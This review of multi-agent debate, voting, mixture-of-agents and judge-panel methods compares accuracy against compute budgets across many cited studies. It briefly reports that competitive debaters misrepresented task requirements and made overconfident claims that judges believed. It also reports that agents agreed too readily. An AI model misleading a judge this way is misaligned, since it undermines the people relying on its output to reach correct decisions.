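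The theory assumes an ideal judge that draws the best possible conclusion from whatever it reads. Let *R*(*X₀*) be this judge's error rate when it sees only the initial answers, and *R*(*X₀*, *M*) its error rate when it also sees the messages *M*.

Chen and colleagues first prove that competition guarantees no improvement, because in the worst case the error rate is exactly *R*(*X₀*), the judge's error rate without the debate. Suppose both debaters write messages that have nothing to do with the truth. An ideal judge will ignore them, and if the judge is ignoring all messages, neither debater can gain by writing something better. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior. The error rate can't be higher than *R*(*X₀*), because the judge can always ignore the debate.

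For consensus-seeking debate, let *Φ*(*M*) be the part of the transcript on which both debaters agree. Then

*R*(*X₀*, *Φ*(*M*)) ≥ *R*(*X₀*, *M*).

Discarding the disagreements can never help an ideal judge, and it does harm whenever one of the discarded points would have changed the decision.

Collaborative debate does at least as well as no debate, and Chen and colleagues state that it does better whenever the messages contain new information about the answer. They combine the three results into a ranking of error rates:

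collaborative ≤ consensus-seeking ≤ competitive = *R*(*X₀*).

The ranking is less decisive than it looks because Chen and colleagues evaluate competitive debate at the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, but the other two protocols at the best one. They acknowledge that competitive debate may also have equilibria with informative messages, and that their result is compatible with experiments in which competitive debate helped a judge. If all three protocols were evaluated at their best equilibria, competitive debate might not come last.

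Two steps in the argument are also weaker than they look. The proof ranks collaboration above consensus by comparing a full transcript with a filtered copy, but agents trying to agree would write different messages in the first place. The proof also assumes that new information reduces errors, which isn't always true. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of an answer, and a message will raise this to 95% with probability two thirds or lower it to 80% with probability one third. The message is informative, but the judge gives the same answer either way and is still right 90% of the time.

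The larger difficulty is that the theorem assumes debaters aim to inform the judge, but in practice an experimenter can only ask for this in a prompt. A model that tends to agree too readily or sound too certain may keep doing so, as happened when Wynn and colleagues offered a payoff for correct answers. Chen and colleagues say that their method relies on prompting, and suggest training models with a reward for informative messages.

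### Finding mistakes in GPT-4's work

Chen and colleagues tested the protocols on RealMistake, a benchmark in which models look for mistakes in GPT-4's responses to three tasks: writing math problems that meet a list of requirements, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether questions are answerable. Different models tend to miss different mistakes. An oracle that always picked the correct verdict when two models disagreed would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model, depending on the pair and the task.

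The score was F2, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged responses that really contain a mistake, with recall *R*, the share of bad responses that the system flags:

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*).

This formula penalizes missed mistakes more than false alarms. The table gives average F2 scores over the three tasks. The first model in each pair also acted as the judge.

| Pair | Stronger model alone | Vote | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
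|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 81.5 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 70.1 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 69.1 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

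Collaborative debate was more accurate than the other protocols for all six pairs of models, and more accurate than the stronger model alone for four of them. Consensus-seeking debate beat the stronger model only when both models were about equally good. Otherwise, its accuracy tended to fall between those of the two models, because the stronger agent gave up correct verdicts to reach agreement.

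Competitive debate did worst every time, often by a wide margin. Judging from the transcripts, the likely reason is that competitive debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, and the judges believed them. The ideal-judge theory can't explain the result, since an ideal judge would have ignored a useless debate and done no worse than without one. Scores also depended heavily on the judge. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama as debaters, the competitive score was 56.4 when GPT-4o-mini judged and 80.2 when Llama did.

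Chen and colleagues repeated the test ten times on the first four model pairs. Collaborative debate beat consensus-seeking debate by 0.6 to 2.6 points. It also beat the stronger model alone by 2.1 to 2.6 points on three pairs. On the fourth, which paired GPT-4o-mini with the weaker Mistral Small, it trailed GPT-4o-mini alone by 1.5 points.

These leads can't all be due to the collaborative goal, because the protocol has other features. Its debaters must support their claims with quotations, which a program checks for an exact match, and must list ways they could be wrong. It also skips the debate when the two initial verdicts agree. Adding this rule to competitive debate improved its scores, but they were still lower than the collaborative protocol's.

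The equal-budget comparison is the most important result. Chen and colleagues compared debate with majority votes over extra samples, drawn from either model alone or from both. At about 14,700 tokens per response, collaborative debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama beat a 14-sample vote from either model. The combined vote levelled off at an F2 of about 82 by 28 calls, still below collaborative debate. Since the combined vote also had extra samples and two different models, these don't explain debate's lead.

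The choice of F2 may explain part of it, because F2 favors systems that flag many responses. If half of all responses contained mistakes, a program that flagged every response would score 83.3, higher than any single model in the table. The published scores imply that collaborative debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama caught every bad math problem, but that about 36% of its warnings were false alarms. On F1, which weighs precision and recall equally, this pair's average lead over the stronger model falls from 4.1 points to 1.4. A fairer comparison would also use a more sensitive vote, for example one that flags a response when only a third of the samples find a mistake.

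The evidence for collaborative debate is weaker on other tasks. Using Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 16 calls per problem, it scored 90.6% on GSM8K, while a vote from Qwen alone scored 90.8%. It solved six of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics contest, while Qwen's vote solved four. With four or eight calls, debate solved three, one fewer than the vote.

### Scoring, roles and confidence

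Other remedies have mostly beaten older debate methods or single answers. The main experiments don't compare them with a vote over the same number of answers, so the results can't show that an improved debate is worth the computation it uses.

In *FREE-MAD*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) score answers throughout the debate instead of counting votes at the end. Each agent's initial answer earns 20 points. In debate round *k*, an agent that keeps its answer adds 20/(*k* + 1) points to it. An agent that switches adds 30/(*k* + 1) points to its new answer and takes 25/(*k* + 1) from its old one. The answer with the most points wins.

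Suppose three of four agents start with the right answer, and one of them switches to the wrong answer in the first round. A vote would now be tied, but the right answer wins on points, by 67.5 to 45. If two of them switch, the wrong answer wins by 60 to 45, although a vote before the debate would have been right. The rule rewards switching more than staying, on the assumption that an agent switches because it has found an error. That assumption is doubtful if harmful switches are as common as Wynn and colleagues found.

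Cui and colleagues therefore add a prompt against conformity, which warns agents that some peers may be spreading wrong answers, forbids them to rely on majority opinion, and tells them to keep their own answer unless they can identify a definite mistake in it. With one round of debate, this prompt and the scoring rule together averaged 64.4% over eight benchmarks, compared with 54.1% for Du and colleagues' format. Most of the gain came from the scoring rule, which reached 61.4% alone, while the prompt alone reached 55.7%. The scoring rule may have helped mainly by breaking ties, since most of the teams had four agents, which can easily tie, and the older method settles ties at random or by taking the first answer. Most benchmarks had only 80 questions.

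In one published transcript, an agent given the new prompt still answers incorrectly. The problem is to work out how long ago a man's son was born, and the correct answer is 253,218 years (the benchmark uses absurdly large numbers). The agent goes through its peers' supposed errors one by one, finds no errors in its own reasoning, and answers 94,858.

Assigning roles by ability has also improved on older debate methods on hard science questions. In *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), every model first writes a trial contribution for every role, such as proposing an answer or attacking one. All the models then score these trials, and each role goes to the model with the highest average. The method was tested with Claude 3.5, Amazon's Nova Premier and Mistral's Pixtral Large on the 448 questions of GPQA. In a debate with opposing sides, it scored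 59.2%, compared with 54.2% when Claude played every role and 50.7% to 55.6% when roles were assigned at random. In a format where agents use different reasoning methods, it scored 66.3%, compared with 58.9% when Claude played every role.

A single answer from Claude scored only 44.4%, but it took much less compute than the method. With three models and three roles, the method needs nine trial contributions and 27 scores before the debate even starts. The scoring is used to match models to roles, but it also has the models judge one another's answers. In one example, a reviewer gave a proposal a low score because it contained an error about a diagram. Some of the gain may come from this judging and not from the debate.

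Letting agents see one another's stated confidence seems less promising. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, changed one feature of a debate at a time, using logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and others may do either. Sharing confidence brought only limited gains, as did changing the order of discussion. The strength of the models and the variety among them mattered most, and pressure from a majority made agents less likely to correct mistakes on their own.

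Zhu and colleagues' theorem about weighting answers by confidence assumes that more confident answers are more often right. In *The Cost of Consensus*, however, all three small models were extremely overconfident, and debate made their confidence a worse guide to which answers were correct.

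## Is one stronger or longer-thinking model a better use of the budget?

A single stronger or longer-thinking model is usually the better use of the budget, as long as it can keep track of the whole problem. One agent with the full thinking budget generally matches or beats a team that splits the same budget, and a single answer from a large model can beat many combined answers from a small one. Teams have an advantage when a task's history grows too long for one agent to use reliably, but much of that advantage comes from starting with a fresh context, which a single agent can also do.

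### One agent against five teams

Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five kinds of multi-agent team the same limit on thinking tokens, which they varied from 100 to 10,000 per question. They used FRAMES, a set of questions that each require several linked facts, and the MuSiQue questions that require four. The published prompts include no supporting documents, so the models had to recall the facts.

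The single agent thinks step by step and answers once. The teams divide the budget as follows:

- Sequential: a planner breaks the question into ordered steps, and a different agent takes each step and passes its result on.
- Subtasks: a planner breaks the question into independent parts, which agents solve at the same time.
- Roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the full question.
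- Debate: two agents answer, then each criticizes the other's answer and offers a better one.
- Ensemble: several agents answer independently.

In every team, the last agent combines the results or picks the final answer. Tran and Kiela ran these tests on two open models, Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models and two datasets.

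| System | 100 tokens | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.6 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Roles | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 42.3 |
| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 38.7 |
| Subtasks | 32.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 39.9 |
| Ensemble | 28.0 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 42.0 |

Debate beat the single agent by 8 points at the smallest budget, but the single agent led by 3 points at 1,000 tokens and by 0.6 points at 10,000, where it was nearly level with three of the teams.

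These averages combine two different patterns. On the open models, whose thinking the experimenters could cut off at the token limit, debate led by only 2.2 points at 100 tokens and trailed at every larger budget.

| Models | Budget | Single agent (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100 | 26.3 | 28.4 |
| Open | 1,000 | 34.2 | 29.1 |
| Open | 10,000 | 35.2 | 32.2 |
| Gemini | 100 | 31.8 | 45.6 |
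| Gemini | 1,000 | 49.4 | 48.4 |
| Gemini | 10,000 | 50.1 | 51.8 |

The Gemini results are hard to interpret because Google's interface treats the thinking budget as a guide, not a hard limit. With a budget of 100 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro used a reported 84 tokens as a single agent and 310 in a debate. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reported count was slightly lower for debate than for the single agent, but its visible thinking was 512 words in debate and 124 as a single agent. Debate makes more calls, and the model seems able to exceed its budget on each one, so most of debate's lead at 100 tokens probably came from extra thinking.

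At large budgets, the token counts are wrong in the other direction. With 10,000 tokens allowed, Flash's reported count as a single agent was 1,687 thinking tokens, but its visible thinking was only 251 words long. Tran and Kiela could not establish how much thinking Gemini did, so they compare the systems by the budget they requested.

Systems with the same token limit can also use very different numbers of tokens. With 10,000 tokens allowed on MuSiQue, Qwen used 1,462 as a single agent and 4,465 in a debate, yet the single agent was more accurate, by 27.1% to 24.4%. Higher limits helped the single agent little because it usually stopped thinking long before it reached them. Tran and Kiela tried to make it think more with a prompt that asked for several interpretations of the question. This raised Flash's MuSiQue score from 33.8% to 36.9%, above debate's 35.4%, but it lowered the open models'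 scores at the same budget.

The experiment is a better test of sequential teamwork than of debate. The debaters were prompted to think privately and output only a final answer, so the critics had no reasoning to check. The published critique template also omits the question, though the software may have supplied it separately. None of the five designs uses a plain majority vote.

The published margins of error are also too narrow. For Qwen's 27.1% on MuSiQue, the interval runs from 26.8% to 27.6%, but the usual formula gives ±2.5 points for 1,175 questions. The comparison with the sequential team still holds, because Tran and Kiela counted the questions that only one system got right. With Flash at 1,000 tokens, the single agent alone got 124 right and the team alone got 72. With Qwen, the counts were 96 and 60. Gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Flash's sequential team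 considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. On 23 of those 124 questions, the team reached the right answer in its thinking but left it out of the final response.

Newer models may not show this gap. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% as a single agent and 48.9% as a sequential team.

### The data processing argument

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent can see, including its earlier reasoning, and *M* the messages that a team derives from *C*. The messages depend on the answer only through the context, so

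I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

where I is the mutual information, as in Chen and colleagues' theory. Suppose a question has four equally likely answers and the context settles which is right, but an agent's summary only narrows the choice to two. Someone who reads only the summary can't be right more than half the time.

The same holds for error rates. A reader of *C* can write the same message and apply any rule that a reader of *M* uses, so the lowest error rate achievable from the context is never higher than the lowest achievable from the messages.

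The inequality is sound, but it compares ideal readers, which extract everything a text implies without needing to think. A model's chain of thought also derives from its context, so by the same inequality it adds no information about the answer. Yet raising the thinking limit from 100 to 1,000 tokens raised the single agent's average accuracy from 29.0% to 41.8%. Real models are limited by computation as well as information, so the inequality doesn't show whether one agent or several will compute the answer more accurately, and it can't rule out a gain from voting.

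It also covers only messages derived from *C*. A teammate that runs a different model or uses a search tool can contribute facts that the single agent never had.

Tran and Kiela claim an advantage for the single agent only under "perfect context utilization", which is the main limit on their result. They predict that teams will become competitive when the single agent uses its context badly.

### When one agent loses track

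To test that prediction, they had Qwen write up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning on MuSiQue questions, damaged the text, and then had the model answer from the damaged version.

| Damage to the reasoning | Single agent (%) | Sequential team (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 50% of tokens replaced at random | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% of tokens replaced at random | 20.0 | 22.5 |
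| 70% of words masked | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 70% of words deleted | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6 | 23.3 |

The team led by more than a point only when random tokens or masks replaced 70% of the reasoning. With half the words deleted, it led by 0.3 points. The team probably did better because each agent wrote a short result after the damage, and the next agent received that result intact. The team's 2.5-point lead at 70% replacement is close to the margin of error, and few real contexts are that garbled. The experiment therefore shows that the ranking can reverse, but not that it often does.

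Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, tested a more realistic problem, in which the record grows as the work goes on. They had gpt-oss-20b keep the running balance of a ledger, one transaction per call, with about 400 tokens for each transaction. Some entries reversed an earlier deposit or released money held earlier, and identified the original transaction only by its number. A single agent kept the whole conversation. In the team, each agent handled five transactions and then gave the next agent a short note containing the balance and the recent entries.

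The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context was below 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was above 36,000. The table shows how often each system ended with exactly the right balance across 100 ledgers of each length.

| Transactions | Single agent (%) | Team (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 64 |
| 50 | 4 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

The team wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent on the shortest ledgers and about the same number on the longest. The team read about 0.2 million tokens per 100-transaction ledger, while the single agent read 2 million because it re-read its whole history at every step.

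Anchan and Sen explain the result as a trade between two costs. A long context makes each step less reliable, and each handoff loses some information. In the simplest version of their model, every agent does one step and the loss of reliability grows steadily with length. A team then wins once the number of steps exceeds

2(*h* + *λs*) / (*λk*),

where *λ* is roughly the added chance of failure per token of context, *k* the tokens each step adds, *h* roughly the added chance of failure from a handoff, and *s* the length of the note. With *λ* = 0.000005, *k* = 400, *h* = 0.02 and *s* = 300, the threshold is 21.5, so the team wins from 22 steps. If *λ* is zero, the team never wins, which agrees with Tran and Kiela's conclusion for an ideal reader. For the five-step agents in the experiment, the measured costs put the crossover at 10 transactions, but Anchan and Sen tested no ledger shorter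 than 20.

The ledger result is stronger evidence for fresh contexts than for teams of agents. Both systems used the same model, and a single agent could do the same thing as the team by writing itself a note every five transactions and clearing its history. The result also isn't evidence for debate, because the agents never discussed an answer.

Length alone also did much less harm than a history the model had to use. When Anchan and Sen put 63,000 tokens of unrelated prose before an arithmetic problem, the same model's calculations were wrong 6.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% without the prose. However, the model left out the requested answer line 25.5% of the time, usually after calculating the right number. A program that checked for that line would have counted these responses as failures.

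### More thinking, more samples or a larger model

If a model stops benefiting from a higher thinking limit, the rest of the budget can go to more samples. Anchan and Sen give a condition for when this is better. As one agent thinks for longer, its error rate falls towards a floor. As the number of samples grows, a majority vote's error rate falls towards a different floor, which is the share of questions that the model gets wrong more often than right. With a large enough budget, the method with the lower floor is more accurate. In one of their illustrations, a short answer is wrong 16% of the time and unlimited thinking would reduce this to 8%. With enough samples, voting would then be more accurate if the model usually failed on fewer than 8% of the questions. They measured neither floor on a real task, so the condition doesn't yet show which method is better for any particular model.

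Using a larger model can improve accuracy more than running a smaller one many times. Wunderlich and colleagues assume that the time per token is proportional to a model's size, so one answer from Llama 3.1 70B takes about as long as nine answers of the same length from Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU-Pro, the large model scored 64.3% with a single chain of thought. The small model stayed below 53% with every method they tried, including voting, debate and mixture-of-agents, even when the set-up took longer than the large model's single answer. At equal computing time, the best small-model set-up was about 13 points behind.

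They also combined the two sizes in their best mixture-of-agents set-up. When the 70B model merged drafts from 8B models, it scored 52.9%, 11 points less than it did alone. The weak drafts evidently misled it more than it corrected them. When the 8B model merged drafts from 70B models, the score was 69.6%, close to the 71.4% with 70B models in both roles. Adding a few weak models to strong ones didn't help either. Three 70B models with two 8B models scored 67.5%, while three 70B models alone, in a smaller set-up, scored 70.1%.

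This is strong evidence for choosing the larger of these two models, but it may not hold for every pair. Wunderlich and colleagues compressed both models to four bits per parameter, which may have hurt the small one more, and neither had built-in reasoning. They cite earlier work in which small models with a majority vote beat much larger ones. The larger model here was also nine times the size of the small one, and a model with less of a size advantage might not beat nine samples. Some users also lack the hardware to run a larger model.

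### Repeating the best model or mixing several

A user can draw every answer from the best available model or add answers from other models. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued for combining models. Their combination of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. On this benchmark, a GPT-4 judge compares each response with a reference response, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for response length.

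Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the test with and without mixing models. In both versions, Qwen1.5-110B merged six responses into one. The merged response won 59.1% of comparisons when each of six models supplied one response, and 65.7% when all six responses came from WizardLM-2, the strongest of those models. They call the single-model version Self-MoA. WizardLM-2 alone won 53.1%, so merging helped, but including the weaker models reduced the benefit.

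AlpacaEval measures a judge's preferences, so the tests with definite answers are more relevant to accuracy. Those tests used three small models, each the best at one of MMLU, MATH, or CRUX, which asks for the inputs or outputs of short Python functions. The general-purpose model merged the responses in both lower rows.

| Method | MMLU (%) | CRUX (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the task's best model | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
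| Best of 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six answers from the task's best model | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |

Repeating the best model beat every mixture on all three tasks, though only narrowly on MMLU. On CRUX and MATH, the best mixture was less accurate than a single answer from the specialist for that task. When the math specialist merged its own answers, it scored 69.8% on MATH, barely above its single-answer score. However, its short context window limited it to merging three answers instead of six.

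Self-MoA had an advantage here, because Li and colleagues ran it with the best model for each task. When they pooled the tasks and used the coding model throughout, Self-MoA averaged 59.7%, slightly below the two best mixtures at 60.0% and 59.9%. But sending each question to the best model for its task for a single answer would have averaged 61.7%, so a user who can tell the tasks apart needs neither method.

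A regression on about 70 combinations of models and temperatures per task estimated the separate effects of the answers' quality and variety. An increase of one standard deviation in the answers' average accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for the same increase in variety. Variety therefore helped when quality stayed the same, but adding a different model often lowered quality. A test with two similarly good models was inconclusive. On MMLU, the mixture scored 70.7%, between the 71.3% and 69.0% that the two models scored separately.

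Two 2026 papers identify conditions under which mixing wins. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that the problem lies in merging the answers. On 42 tasks, a mixed team won 81% of comparisons with a single model when judges selected one of its answers, but only 18% when a model blended them. A team of identical models won 51% with selection. In their theory, mixing pays if the selector closes more than this share of the gap between an average answer and the best one:

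*s** = (*μ* − *M*) / (*O* − *M*),

where *μ* is the quality of the best single model, *M* the team's average and *O* the average quality of its best answer to each task. If these are 70, 60 and 85, the selector must close 40% of the gap. The measured advantages were probably inflated, since they shrank by 53% to 67% when judges that had taken no part in the selection did the scoring. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

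*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found evidence both for using one stronger model and for combining several. Across all 455 possible trios from 15 models of unequal quality, a majority vote was on average less accurate than the trio's best member, by 10 points on MMLU-Pro and 2 points on an easier mix of tasks. But when Chen chose six models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three of them beat combining three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 2.0-point lead was not statistically significant.

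## Do different models make different enough mistakes?

Different models usually don't make different enough mistakes. Models from different companies tend to be wrong on the same questions, so a panel of nine or even 21 judges can provide only about as much information as two or three independent ones. A vote among different models still tends to be more accurate than the panel's average member, but studies disagree about whether it is more accurate than the best one. Letting the models debate before they vote has added little or no accuracy.

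### How shared errors weaken a vote

The case for panels rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. Under this theorem, adding voters makes a majority more accurate as long as they err independently and each is right more than half the time. If nine such voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time.

The theorem does not hold unless the judges err independently. If nine judges are wrong on the same questions, their vote is no more accurate than any one of them. Real panels fall between these extremes, and the usual measure of the overlap is the correlation *r* between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they miss the same questions. If two judges each miss 30% of questions, they will both miss 9% of all questions when their errors are independent and about 17% when the correlation is 0.391.

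Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies a formula from survey statistics to convert this correlation into an effective number of votes. For *k* judges with an average error correlation of *r*,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from comparing variances. If *v* is the variance of a single judge's errors, the share of a panel that is wrong has variance *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* across questions. For *n* independent judges, the variance would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of votes.

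Kohli measured an average *r* of 0.391 on one dataset. At that correlation, five judges are equivalent to 1.95 independent votes, nine to 2.18 and a hundred to 2.52. As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/*r*, so adding more judges can never raise the equivalent above about 2.6 independent votes.

The effective number of votes does not determine how accurate the majority is. The variance measures how much the share of wrong judges varies, but the majority's accuracy depends on how often that share exceeds one half. The two invented panels below answer two-option questions. They have nearly the same individual accuracy and the same correlation, but one panel's majority is right 20 percentage points more often.

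| Panel of nine judges | Each judge right (%) | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All miss 14% of questions; each gets 82% of the rest | 70 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 85 |
| All get 48% of questions; each gets 43% of the rest | 70 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 65 |

In the 85% panel, most errors are scattered among judges who are usually right, so voting removes them. In the 65% panel, the errors fall on questions where each judge is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so voting makes them more common. A low effective number therefore suggests that the votes overlap, but a direct test is needed to find out whether a panel is more accurate than its members.

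### Wrong in the same way

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study to measure how often different models make the same mistakes. It covered 349 models on one set of benchmark results and 71 on another. If two models both answer a four-option question incorrectly, they will pick the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. According to Kohli's summary, on some benchmarks the models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong.

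Some of the overlap has an obvious cause, such as the base shared by two Llama models. It is harder to explain why a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, since neither company has announced any connection between them. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, which is a problem for anyone assembling a panel from the best models available.

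Faulty answer keys can make models' mistakes look more alike than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on the more than 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual shares were spread evenly between 23% and 100%, so the models did share misconceptions. But on seven questions at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer, and six of those questions had a mistaken key or more than one correct option. As models improve, mislabelled questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors, which may partly explain why the errors of accurate models look so similar.

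### Nine judges and their best member

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), by Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, helped make panels of judge models popular. According to Kohli, they found that panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed single large judges on six datasets, but they used the average individual judge as the baseline. A panel can beat its average member without beating its best one, in which case a user who knows which member is best has no reason to run the others.

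In May 2026, Kohli compared a panel of nine models with its best member on four datasets. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. Each of these three datasets had 1,000 items, with labels from 100 people per item, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, the task is to choose the better of two chatbot responses.

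| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's vote (%) | Best judge (%) | Predicted vote if judges were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The best single judge tied with the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9.1% of the time.

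Kohli identified the best judge in hindsight, from the same labels used to score the panel. A user choosing in advance might not have picked it, because the best judge varied by dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on SNLI and RewardBench, but Qwen3-32B came first on MNLI. A user who chose Claude for its RewardBench score would have beaten the panel by 6.5 points on SNLI but lost to it by 3.7 on MNLI, where Claude scored 68.3%. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, so a user who picked one at random would have scored about 4.5 points below the panel on average.

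The last column of the table does not show what a better panel could achieve. Kohli calculated it by sorting the items into three groups according to how much people disagreed about them, then simulating judges that erred independently within each group. If anything else makes an item hard for language models, the errors they share as a result count as lost independence, even though no choice of models could remove those errors entirely.

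Some of the shared errors are also debatable. Of the 51 items that every judge missed, 36 came from the third of the dataset that people disagreed about most, and on 22 no label won a majority among people. Human disagreement can't fully explain the shared errors, though, since RewardBench has fixed answers and errors on it were even more correlated, at 0.44.

Kohli reports that people are more independent than models. Simulated panels of ten people had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three datasets with human labels. This comparison probably overstates the difference between people and models, for two reasons. Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100 for each item, so the simulated people had no habits that carried over from one item to the next. The most common human label was also the answer key, so a mistake most people share would count as the right answer rather than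 as a correlated error.

Pairs of models from different developers had only slightly less correlated errors than pairs from the same developer, with an average correlation of 0.39 compared with about 0.44. The three pairs with the most correlated errors each combined models from different developers, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. On MNLI, asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

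More complex ways of counting the votes didn't help much either. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating each judge's typical errors from the pattern of votes. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the plain vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges erred independently. A third method, which gave less weight to judges that duplicated others, gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

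### A panel that beat every member

Two months later, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) reported the opposite result in *SynthAVE*, with a panel that was hardly more independent. They used seven models from different developers, each with three different prompts, as 21 judges to check product listings in four languages. Each judge read a product's description and a proposed attribute, such as "color: silver", and decided whether the description supported the attribute, contradicted it or did neither.

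The 21 judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Yet the majority was right on 95.0% of the 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Scarinci and colleagues chose that judge using the same labels they used to score the panel, so its score may have benefited from luck. That bias favors the single judge, so it can't explain the panel's higher accuracy.

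The labels are biased toward the panel, though. Every product came with a label from the program that generated it. When the panel's majority agreed with that label, which happened for 88.9% of products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted it without human review. On these products, the panel was therefore counted as correct by definition, and any judge that disagreed with it was counted as wrong.

To check this shortcut, an expert reviewed 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12, all in cases where the judges had been split. If that rate holds for all the accepted labels, about 2% of the dataset has a wrong label that the panel endorsed. Correcting those labels would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93% and put the best judge's between 90% and 94%, depending on how often that judge had been right to dissent. Using a second expert's labels instead would have overturned only five of the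 400. At that rate, the panel would stay at least a point ahead even if the best judge had been right on every corrected label. The panel's lead is therefore probably real but smaller than the published three points.

Using different models helped much more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%. The errors of one model under two prompts had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for two different models. That difference in correlation is larger than the one Kohli found between same-developer and different-developer pairs of judges, but even Kohli's same-developer pairs were two different models.

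A unanimous vote was also more reliable in the product panel than in Kohli's. Experts found nothing to correct in 100 product labels on which all 21 judges agreed, which suggests an error rate below about 3%, while Kohli's panel was wrong at three times that rate when unanimous. The product questions have clearer answers, and the typical judge got 88% of them right, so most of the panel can have been wrong together on fewer questions. With about the same number of effective votes, the product panel had an error rate of 5%, compared with 12% for its average member, while Kohli's panel on MNLI had an error rate of 28%, compared with 32% for its average member.

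### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The clearest case of a panel scoring below a single model comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote among all 15 scored 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%, a difference of 19 questions.

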